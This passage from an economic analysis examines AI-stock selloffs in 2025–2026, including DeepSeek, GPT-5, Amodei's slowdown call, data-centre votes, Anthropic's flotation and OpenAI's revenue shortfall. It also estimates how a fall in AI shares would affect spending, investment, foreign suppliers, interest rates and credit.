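| 19 August 2025 | Disappointment with GPT-5, and an MIT report on business returns | Plateau and revenue shortfall | Nvidia −3.5%, AMD −5.4% | Down 1–2% | −0.6% |
| 14 September 2026 | Amodei's call for slower development | Deliberate slowdown | Nvidia −3.3% | Communication services, which include Alphabet and Meta, +2.8% | −0.5% |
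| 5 November 2026 | Midterm votes on data centres | Building slowdown | Nvidia −9.3%, AMD −17.3% | Down 2–4% | −4.4% |
| 16–20 November 2026 (whole week) | Anthropic's flotation, interest rates, financing, trouble at Nvidia | Mixed | Nvidia −22.7% | Meta and Microsoft down over 1% before the market opened on the 20th | −8.6% |
| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI's revenue behind target | Revenue shortfall | Nvidia −7.8%, AMD −8.0%, Broadcom −7.8% | Microsoft −9% over the week | −1.5% |

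### Two early scares

DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched the best American reasoning models of January 2025, and the company said the computing used to train its underlying model cost less than $6 million. Investors feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia fell 17%, and shares in Vistra, an electricity company that hoped to supply data centres, fell 28%. But more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and Nvidia alone accounted for most of the index's 1.5% loss.

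Nvidia regained 8.9% the next day, and the S&P 500 set a new record on 19 February. Nvidia's shares took until June to return to their price before the scare, partly because of President Trump's tariffs in April. Chip orders never dropped as investors had feared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was about $39 billion at the time and had nearly tripled by October 2026. The episode is therefore evidence of how investors react when they fear a slowdown in building, but we can learn little from it about the effects of a real one.

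The scare of August 2025 came closer to testing how markets would react to a plateau in AI capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Share prices didn't fall in response, and the S&P 500 set records the following week. Shares fell on 19 August, after press coverage of an MIT report that found 95% of the organisations it studied had earned no measurable return on generative AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also just told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI.

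The report was weak evidence of a revenue shortfall because it relied on about 50 interviews, 150 survey responses and a review of public projects. Investors were also waiting for a speech on 22 August by Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. The S&P 500 fell a little each day until the speech, losing 1.5% in total. It regained nearly all of this when Powell hinted at lower interest rates, and set another record on 28 August.

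### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On Monday morning, an index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6%, as Roytburg reports, but Nvidia ended the day only 3.3% lower.

According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), the technology sector lost 1.7% and industrial companies, which include makers of data-centre equipment, lost 1.4%. Communication services gained 2.8%. Alphabet and Meta dominate that sector, so they probably rose too, which fits the idea that hyperscalers can gain by building less. These moves largely cancelled out, leaving the S&P 500 down 0.48% and the Nasdaq down 0.56%. CBS News reported a larger loss of 1%, presumably from earlier in the day.

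There was plenty of other bad news. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel, a recent report had shown high inflation, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. OpenAI also postponed its IPO to 2027. Oil and interest rates could explain the whole fall in the S&P 500, but not why communication services rose while chipmakers fell.

The effect did not last. On 6 October, Nvidia and the S&P 500 both reached record highs. The index was at about 7,817, which was 2.6% above its close on 14 September.

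### The votes on data centres

AI shares sold off in mid-October, and Alphabet fell 13% on the 29th. On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, the S&P 500 was still only about 3% below its record.

The S&P 500 gained 1.6% on 4 November, after the midterm elections, helped by an 8% fall in the price of oil, but the rally lasted only one day. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that companies exposed to data-centre construction were already falling. Vistra lost 14% and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, lost 13%, because investors feared that states would ban new data centres. Nvidia slipped 3%, while some of the hyperscalers rose. These are the moves to expect if data-centre construction slows.

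On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, which put it in a correction. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives losses of 17.3% for AMD, 9.8% for CoreWeave and 2–4% for each of the four hyperscalers. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 ended lower (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout*, 2026). The investment manager Jay Hatfield called the sell-off "a true panic" and blamed it entirely on chip stocks and a potential slowdown in the AI trade.

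The delay makes it harder to attribute the whole fall to the votes, because investors had known most of the results for a day. Some of the fall may have been a late response to the results' implications, since newly elected governors could restrict construction too. But the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm also fell about 11% after weak technology earnings, oil prices rose again, and Asian markets had dropped overnight. Interest rates are an unlikely cause, because the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%.

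The one-day figure also exaggerates the damage. The S&P 500 lost about 2.8% over the two days after the election, but by 13 November it had recovered to 7,562, almost exactly its level on election day. If the votes permanently reduced the value of AI companies, good news elsewhere offset that loss in the index.

### The week of Anthropic's flotation

The worst fall came in the week of 16–20 November. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on Thursday the 19th and rose as high as $115.10. They closed that day 17% above the offer price and fell 8.5% on Friday, to $88.91. Mark Hackett, a strategist at Nationwide, thought the slide in Anthropic's shares had dragged down other AI companies (quoted in Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

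On Friday alone, Nvidia lost 14% and the S&P 500 lost 3.7%. The semiconductor index fell 10.7%, according to Lee's article *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (2026) on the South Korean news site iNews24. By then Nvidia was 47.5% below its October record and the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its own.

News reports disagreed about how the week ranked historically:

- KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year* describes it as the Dow's worst week since March 2020, and the worst since April 2025 for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq.
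- Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives April 2025 for all three.
- Croucher calls it the Nasdaq's steepest weekly drop since 2020.
- IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) gives March 2020, but for the narrower Nasdaq 100.

Based on closing prices, the S&P 500 lost 9.1%, the Nasdaq Composite 10.0% and the Dow 7.9% in the week of the April 2025 tariffs. In November 2026 they lost 8.6%, 10.0% and 8.0%, so KSL is right about the S&P 500 and the Dow. The Nasdaq's losses were the same to one decimal place, so neither description of its week is badly wrong.

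### Separating the causes of the November fall

The relative size of the indexes' losses suggests that the week's fall was not a verdict on AI, although headlines treated it as one. From Monday to Thursday the Dow, which has the least technology of the three main indexes, fell the most. It lost 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for the S&P 500 and 5.0% for the Nasdaq, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday the order reversed, with the Nasdaq down 5.3% and the Dow down 1.9%. Nearly three-fifths of the S&P 500's loss that week therefore came before the day on which AI shares clearly led the fall.

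Fear of higher interest rates is a good explanation for Thursday's fall. More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, and health care was one of the weakest sectors, though it has little to do with AI. Minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting had shown that almost all officials expected to raise rates again in December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) adds that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that data-centre construction could help overheat the economy. A slowdown in AI construction would ease that worry.

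Interest rates do not explain Friday's fall in technology shares. The ten-year yield dropped by as much as 14 basis points, to 4.91%, while technology shares lost 7.1% and makers of everyday goods gained 0.7%. Yields probably fell because investors moved out of shares and into bonds. Long-term rates do not explain the market's losses over the whole autumn either. The ten-year yield was near 5% in mid-September and slightly lower on 20 November, yet the S&P 500 lost 9.3% in between.

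**Financing.** AI companies depend on outside funding, and investors doubted that it would continue. *综述丨科技股暴跌拖累美股整体进入回调区间*, a Xinhua article by Liu Yanan (2026), reports the analyst Dan Ives's view that Anthropic's IPO had drained cash from the market while a stronger dollar tightened financial conditions. The IPO was too small to explain much of the fall on its own. It raised $79.4 billion, while companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value that week. Even if each dollar raised had cut the value of other shares by five dollars, the IPO would account for only about a tenth of the loss.

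A more serious concern was that Nvidia would stop supporting the neoclouds that buy its chips. CoreWeave fell 12% on Friday to $39.46, below the $40 at which it first sold shares in March 2025. But Nvidia, Micron and AMD fell slightly more. Their finances are much stronger than CoreWeave's, so they should have fallen less if financing had been the main fear that day.

**Limits on data centres.** Liu reports that Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners attributed the repricing to slower construction, scarcer funding and slower profit growth, among other reasons. This worry was just over two weeks old, and the S&P 500 had already recovered from the first shock. It probably mattered more as a reason not to buy AI shares after they fell. Dow Jones's report for Morningstar also lists possible American legislation among several fears that together threatened to reduce construction.

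Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November amid a personal scandal and questions about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. On Friday, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. These problems probably explain why Nvidia's stock fell so far after the company announced excellent results. But Nvidia was about 5% of the S&P 500, so its 22.7% loss directly accounted for only about 1.2 percentage points of the index's 8.6% fall that week.

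The indirect effect may have been larger. Nvidia finances some of its customers, and its sales are one of the main measures of demand for AI, so doubts about its accounts could make investors trust the whole industry's figures less. A short-seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had also published a critical report on AMD.

It is impossible to say exactly how much each of these causes contributed. The broad fall early in the week points to interest rates and a general retreat from risk, and Friday's fall points to AI. An AI slowdown was at most one of several causes of the correction.

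### The partial recovery

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares rose sharply. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) calls that week Wall Street's best in more than a year. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% and the Nasdaq 6.7%. Both were still on course for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

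AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) describes Huang's return as one of the big drivers of the recovery. By the afternoon of 1 December, Nvidia's shares were about 26% above their close on 20 November. That accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's rise of about 7%, so most of the recovery, like most of the fall, came from other companies.

| Close | S&P 500 | Below its October record | Nasdaq Composite | Below its October record |
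|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 7,817 | – | about 27,590 | – |
| 4 November | 7,689 | 1.6% | 25,737 | 6.7% |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 5.9% | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 13 November | 7,562 | 3.3% | 25,136 | 8.9% |
| 19 November | 7,176 | 8.2% | 23,879 | 13.4% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 11.6% | 22,618 | 18.0% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 6.6% | 24,130 | 12.5% |
| 3 December | 7,406 | 5.3% | 24,773 | 10.2% |
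| 4 December | 7,297 | 6.7% | 24,187 | 12.3% |

The recovery stalled on Friday 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's revenue. Xinhua puts that revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's fourth-quarter target. That implies a target of around $62 billion. Customers had also given OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, a muted response.

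Of the six episodes, this is the clearest case of a revenue shortfall, and the largest share price falls fit that explanation. CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close, more than any of the large chipmakers, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Both companies have built data centres to rent to OpenAI, so they would lose revenue early if it could not pay.

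The shortfall may reflect a problem at OpenAI more than in the industry as a whole. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter and had already reached an annual rate of $68 billion, so some of the customers OpenAI lost or failed to win may have gone to Anthropic. In that case, flat revenue at OpenAI would be bad for its investors and the companies that lease it data centers, but it would not mean that customers were paying less for AI overall.

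That day, the news site Semafor also reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, and senators had questioned Huang the day before about chips that reached China. The government reported that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 85,000. The weak figure hurt confidence in the economy, but it also led traders to expect two interest-rate rises in 2027 instead of three, which supported shares outside technology.

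By that day's close, the S&P 500 had regained about 43% of what it lost between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq about 32%. The S&P 500 was still up 6.6% for the year and the Nasdaq 4.1%. On 20 November, David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management had compared the correction to "a mild cold" and thought it should be over in a week or two. Two weeks later, the S&P 500 was less than 10% below its record, but the Nasdaq was at least 10% below its own.

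### Did the kind of slowdown matter?

The index fell least when the news was a call for slower development and most when it was about construction, money and Nvidia. That fits the earlier estimate that a short deliberate delay costs shareholders little while a lasting drop in chip orders costs them a lot. However, six episodes is a small sample, and people remember these six because share prices fell. A fair comparison would include bad news that investors ignored. For example, new AI debt had shrunk sharply by September, but the S&P 500 still set a record on 6 October.

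The state of the market matters as well. In September investors were sitting on large gains. By mid-November they had been losing money for weeks, and some who had borrowed to buy shares may have had to sell. The same news might have caused a much larger fall in November than in September.

The episodes differed more clearly in how far the losses spread. For each 1% that Nvidia lost, the S&P 500 lost 0.09% after DeepSeek, 0.17% in August 2025, 0.15% in September 2026 and 0.19% on 4 December. The equivalent figures were 0.47% on 5 November and 0.38% in the week of the flotation. In the first four cases, other shares rose or barely moved, and the index lost 1.5% at most, even when Nvidia lost 17%. The S&P 500 entered a correction only when shares outside AI fell too, and in November there were separate reasons for those shares to fall.

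### Did investors believe the September call?

Luria objects that the market had no real slowdown to react to. No company had announced a halt to training, and he told Roytburg, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." If most investors agreed with him, the small fall on 14 September shows only that they didn't expect a slowdown.

Investors do not seem to have dismissed the call completely. Semiconductor shares fell almost 6% in a morning while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, a split that higher oil prices and interest rates would not normally produce. But a small change in belief is enough to explain it. If a credible slowdown would cut Nvidia's share price by 40%, and investors had previously thought one very unlikely, a fall of 3.3% means they raised its probability by only about eight percentage points. If a credible slowdown would cut the price by just 15%, they raised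 the probability by 22 points.

Nobody knows which view is right, so the size of the September fall is a poor guide to what a real slowdown would do. Nvidia's record three weeks later fits Luria's view, since investors may have stopped worrying once no halt followed. Or they may have believed a slowdown was coming but expected it to be mild, because Amodei had explicitly rejected stopping training.

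The ratio of the S&P 500's fall to Nvidia's is more useful, because doubt about a slowdown should shrink both falls by about the same proportion. If the S&P 500 loses 0.15% for each 1% that Nvidia loses, Nvidia would have to fall almost 70% to take the index down by 10%. Since doubt alone cannot explain this difference, the index held up so well compared with chipmakers because investors expected other companies, especially hyperscalers, to lose little or even gain.

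The ratio might not hold in a severe slowdown, because hyperscalers could also lose large cloud customers and investors might have to sell unrelated shares. The November votes were legally binding and came with much larger losses across the market, so investors may take binding limits more seriously than essays. But the votes also restricted construction, which directly affects chip orders, so they differed from the September call in two ways. A binding limit on training would separate the effects of these two differences, but no government had imposed one by early December 2026.

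## How a fall in AI shares would affect spending and growth

A fall in share prices leaves data centres and factories intact, so it harms the wider economy only if people or companies respond by buying less. Households may spend less because they are poorer, American companies may build fewer data centres, and foreign companies that supply the equipment may lose orders. Losses to lenders could make these effects worse.

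The American economy was growing quickly before the November correction. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, with consumer spending up 3.8% and business investment up 12.7%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks AI largely drove both, with gains on shares encouraging people to spend. If that is right, a collapse in AI shares would threaten both consumer spending and business investment.

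### Household spending

People tend to spend more when their shares, homes or other assets rise in value, and less when those assets fall. Economists call this the wealth effect. It is hard to measure because shares often rise when the economy is improving, and people would spend more then anyway.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, got around this problem by comparing different parts of the United States:

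1. People in some areas own many more shares, relative to local incomes, than people in others. When the national market rises, the areas with more shares gain more wealth.
2. If people spend some of that gain, businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants and shops, should hire more workers there.
3. Factories that sell to the whole country should not hire more in those areas, because their customers live everywhere.

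Employment followed this pattern. The result for factories makes another explanation less likely. If the areas with more shares simply had industries that do well in good times, their factories would probably have hired more people too.

The study estimates that households spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth, using an economic model to convert changes in jobs into changes in spending. It also calculates that a 20% rise in share prices increases total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, unless the central bank acts to prevent it. If a 20% fall reduces hours by the same amount, the lost work would equal about 1.1 million American jobs.

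A $10 trillion loss would therefore cut household spending by about $320 billion a year, or a little under 1% of America's GDP of roughly $34 trillion. Households held about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to *What If?*, a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser. If these holdings have since grown in line with the S&P 500, they are now worth around $60 trillion, and share prices would have to fall about 17% to produce a $10 trillion loss. A 10% fall would cut spending by about $190 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP, if prices stayed down.

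The effect on GDP could be smaller than this, because some of the lost spending would have gone to imports. It could also be larger, because waiters and shop workers who lost hours would spend less too.

The richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of all the shares that households hold, according to Federal Reserve data. Rich people usually change their spending less for each dollar they gain or lose, but the 3.2-cent estimate already includes this effect because it is based on how actual shareholders behaved. Inequality matters more for who gets hurt. If a wealthy couple postpones a new kitchen after a bad year in the market, the builder who loses the work may own no shares.

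Falls that soon reverse reduce spending much less. If a $10 trillion loss lasted two months, it would reduce spending by at most about $53 billion, or 0.2% of a year's GDP, and probably by less, because households take time to adjust their spending. If the S&P 500's 6.7% loss between its October record and 4 December became permanent, it would eventually reduce yearly spending by about 0.4% of GDP.

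Slow adjustment also means households had probably not finished responding to earlier gains. A fall in share prices would then partly cancel spending increases still to come, so spending might stop growing for a while without dropping.

### Data-centre building after imports

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. If an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP stays the same.

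Much of the equipment bought in the AI boom is imported, so GDP counts it as investment and then subtracts it as imports. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reports that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter American growth, which the government had by then revised up to 4.3%. The newspaper concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, but the subtraction only cancels the investment that the same equipment adds. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that the two contributions to growth were about equal in size that quarter. Imports were also unusually high because companies were hurrying to beat a tariff that took effect on 4 December.

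The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much the boom has added to the American economy since it began in mid-2024. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, to simulate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports. The share was about 90% for computers and 80% for communication equipment, but only 10% for construction.

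In the simulation, the data-centre building boom raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. When Furman added the rise in AI share prices, the GDP gain roughly doubled, to about 0.6%, and the fall in unemployment grew to about 0.3 points.

Other estimates are much larger. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. There are several reasons why such estimates can differ from Furman's:

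- Some count all spending on AI equipment, while others subtract the imports.
- Some include software or all computers, while Furman counts only the increase above an earlier trend.
- A figure for one quarter's growth, expressed as an annual rate, can be much higher than the average over two years.
- Adding up AI spending ignores what the money, workers and materials would otherwise have done.

The last point matters because the economy was already near full employment. In Furman's simulation, the Federal Reserve responded to the AI boom by setting its interest rate about 0.35 percentage points higher, which held back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. Construction of commercial buildings such as offices and factories, excluding data centres and power facilities, fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but it competed with these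 projects for builders and finance.

Furman's estimate could be too low. He explains in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to produce small effects, partly because its equations rely on data from calm periods. The model also handles supply chains and the financial system poorly. But trade data suggest that the true import share could be above 75%, which would make the effect of construction even smaller.

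### When spending stops rising

GDP growth depends on how much spending changes, so data-centre building can stop supporting growth while it is still at a record level. Suppose the part of this spending that goes to what American companies and workers produce is worth 0.2% of GDP in the first year, 0.4% in the second and 0.6% in the third. It would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in both the second and third years. If it stayed at 0.6% in the fourth year, it would add nothing, and if it fell back to 0.4%, it would take about 0.2 points off growth.

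Furman's simulations give a rough estimate of how much growth would slow if data-centre spending stopped rising. If extra data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP at the end of 2026, GDP will be 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP will be 0.7% higher. The difference between the two cases is only about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, because so much of the equipment is imported.

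Estimates that don't subtract imports can make a slowdown look much more dangerous. If AI investment adds 1.3 percentage points to growth and then levels off, that whole contribution disappears. But imports of AI equipment would also stop rising, which would offset most of the loss.

Support from building may fade even if nothing goes wrong, because analysts already expect hyperscalers' spending to level off after 2027.

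The wealth effect works the same way. When share prices rise for several years, households keep raising their spending in response. If prices then stay flat, this boost eventually ends and consumer spending grows more slowly, even though nobody has lost money. A long period of flat AI shares could therefore slow the economy a little without a correction.

### Suppliers in Asia and elsewhere

In a slowdown, a fall in imports would protect American GDP but reduce other countries' exports. On Furman's figures, the boom has raised American imports of equipment by about 1% of GDP, or $330 billion a year. If building fell halfway back to its old trend, foreign suppliers would lose about $165 billion of yearly sales. South Korea and Taiwan, which have a combined GDP of about $3 trillion, would bear only part of this loss, because Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand and other countries also supply AI equipment.

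In October 2026 the IMF said that expensive energy and demand for AI were dividing the world economy. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes its view that growth "is being reallocated across countries" according to how exposed they are to each. The countries doing best sell AI hardware and depend little on imported energy. Many poorer countries import energy and sell little to the AI industry.

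The IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Growth has also become more concentrated. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now produce 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April.

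South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. If Korean exports stayed at their September level for a year, their annual growth would drop from over 80% to zero. Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices for memory chips, which could fall quickly if customers ordered less. The export boom has also hidden weak consumer spending in several Asian economies and helped them cope with expensive oil, so a slowdown would expose both problems.

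The suppliers have few alternative customers. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. But the IMF's forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so a gentle slowdown should not lower those forecasts much.

Countries that sell no AI equipment could also lose money, because foreigners own a large amount of American stock. Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that in a severe case the losses "could spread around the world" through these holdings.

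### Scenarios for a larger fall

In October 2025 the IMF modelled a moderate correction in AI shares combined with tighter financial conditions, and found that the two together would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points (*Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, 2026). The IMF added that the loss could be larger if technology investment dropped sharply, productivity disappointed and shares fell further.

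A year later the IMF considered a harsher case. 凤凰网, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes three scenarios from its autumn forecasts:

- AI spreads widely and raises productivity, so growth is strong and inflation stays under control.
- AI succeeds, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers at first, although the productivity gains arrive later.
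- AI or its profits fall well short of expectations, and investors lose confidence. American investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar all fall.

In the third scenario, world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise have matched the IMF's 3.4% forecast for 2027, it would be as low as about 2.1%. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast, and it did not say which scenario was most likely.

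The best-known warning about the United States comes from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the IMF. In *A meltdown like no other?*, Gopinath (2025) argued that the downturn after a crash would be unlikely to be as short and mild as the one after the dot-com bust. Gopinath calculated that a fall as large as the dot-com one could cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of GDP in 2024. According to a summary of Gopinath's interview on The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), losses abroad could add $15 trillion, and American growth could drop by two percentage points and stop. Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Gopinath had raised the estimate of the damage to American GDP to about 2.5 points, enough for lost wealth alone to cause a recession.

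If households spend 3.2 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $640 billion a year, or 2.2% of GDP in 2024. The wealth effect can therefore account for all of the two-point loss without any fall in investment. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* calculates a somewhat smaller effect, with a fall like the dot-com bust reducing American households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP.

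In Furman's simulation, the effect is much milder. If the data-centre boom ends and the gains on AI shares disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession".

| Estimate | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares and tighter finance | World growth 0.4 points lower |
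| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint; investment, exports and shares fall | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| Bank of England | Fall in AI shares | UK GDP up to 2.2 points lower |
| Furman | Building boom and gains on AI shares disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower, then 0.25 |
| The Economist | Shares fall as in the dot-com bust | US spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | Shares fall as in the dot-com bust | US GDP about 2.5 points lower |

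Furman and Gopinath disagree less than the table suggests, because they consider different shocks. Furman removes only the gains linked to AI, and in the simulation the Federal Reserve lowers interest rates in response. Gopinath considers a fall like the dot-com bust, with a loss of $20 trillion, nearly 40% of what households held in shares and funds in mid-2025. Chinn's *What If?* makes the same comparison but uses a fall of 26%, which would cost households about $13 trillion.

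The 0.5-point loss seems a reasonable estimate for a fall in AI shares that does not spread to most other shares or frighten lenders. It would be too low for a crash across the whole market. FRB/US cannot simulate how a financial panic would develop. Furman presents the result as the output of one model.

### Why the 2001 recession was mild

American share prices roughly halved between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the recession lasted only eight months, from March to November 2001, and GDP still grew by about 1% in 2001. The job market took much longer to recover. Unemployment rose from about 4% in 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003.

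Economic policy helped soften the 2001 downturn. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, while inflation was fairly low. The government had a budget surplus when the downturn began, and Congress cut taxes. House prices also kept rising, which offset part of what households lost on shares.

Conditions in late 2026 were less favourable. The portion of household wealth held in shares was about a quarter larger than at the height of the dot-com boom, according to The Economist. Government debt was already about 120% of GDP when Gopinath gave the interview in December 2025, and borrowing was expensive. That would make a large tax cut or spending programme harder to finance, though Congress could still pass one.

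Foreign suppliers would bear more of the loss in an AI slowdown than they did in 2001, when business investment fell sharply and American companies had produced much of the equipment that firms stopped buying. This would reduce the harm to the American economy. The main danger would come from households cutting their spending, and the size of that danger depends on how far the whole stock market falls and how long it stays down.

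### What could soften the blow

Less AI construction would make some things cheaper. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that demand from AI has pushed up prices over the past two years, and that shoppers now pay more for consumer electronics as a result. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after a long period in which they usually fell. If data centres needed fewer chips and less electricity, other buyers would probably pay less for both.

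Workers and money could also move to other industries. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* that AI's demand for capital raises the cost of finance and crowds out investment elsewhere. Housing is likely to benefit from a slowdown in AI. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers. Electricians can move quite easily from data centres to apartment buildings, though a factory that makes memory chips for AI is much harder to convert.

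Gains in other shares would reduce the wealth effect. If households lost $10 trillion on AI shares but gained $3 trillion on their other shares, they would cut yearly spending by about $224 billion instead of $320 billion. Gains in other shares offset losses to some extent in 2000 and on several days in the autumn of 2026, but not in the worst weeks.

The economy would lose little productivity at first. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in that growth probably has older causes. The loss could be larger in the long run if AI progress plateaued. Georgieva thinks AI could eventually add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over a decade, and some of that gain depends on better models.

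### How much interest rates could help

Cutting interest rates would be the quickest way to help the whole economy. Lower rates make mortgages and business loans cheaper, and they support share prices by reducing the rate at which investors discount future profits.

Inflation limited the Federal Reserve's ability to cut interest rates in late 2026. According to Xinhua, the IMF does not expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until the middle of 2028. In early December, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate within days. Some of the inflation came from the war in the Middle East, and an AI slowdown would not remove that cause. The Federal Reserve might therefore hesitate to cut rates after a moderate fall in shares, for fear that inflation would stay high.

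The Federal Reserve could still help by cancelling interest rate increases that investors expected, as traders began to predict after November's weak jobs report. A mild AI slowdown might even help the Fed, which was trying to cool the economy while AI spending added to demand. A half-point drop in growth would be less of a problem in these conditions than in a weak economy with low inflation.

In a severe slump, lower spending would reduce inflation and give the Federal Reserve more room to cut interest rates. But central banks usually want to see inflation falling before they cut rates a lot, and by then some businesses would already have laid off workers.

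Kevin Warsh, who now leads the Federal Reserve, has made a different case for lower rates, arguing that AI will raise productivity so much that the economy can grow faster without more inflation. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* reports that leading academic economists rejected this argument in a *Financial Times* poll. If AI capabilities plateaued, his argument would be weaker still, but the fall in demand would give him a more conventional reason to cut rates.

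In the IMF's third scenario, the dollar falls, which would help American exporters but make imports more expensive. The Federal Reserve would then have to choose between lowering rates to support jobs and keeping them higher to prevent a new rise in prices.

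## How debt could turn a share price fall into a credit problem

Someone who buys a share with savings is poorer if its price halves, but has nothing to repay and can wait for a recovery. A company with loans has to pay interest and repay what it borrowed on fixed dates, whatever its shares are worth. If it can't, it defaults, and its lenders lose money too.

Losses on loans can spread because many lenders have also borrowed money. Suppose a lender has made $100 of loans with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of its own, and must keep its own money at 10% of its loans. If $5 of the loans go bad, it has $95 of loans and $5 of its own money. Unless it can add to that $5, it has to cut its loans to $50. The $5 loss has then removed $45 of lending, mostly to borrowers who were paying on time.

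This helps explain why the crash of 2000–02 did less damage than the crisis of 2008. Shareholders lost trillions of dollars in the dot-com crash, but much of it was their own money. The early losses on American mortgages were smaller, but they hit banks and funds that had borrowed heavily, which then cut lending to the rest of the economy.

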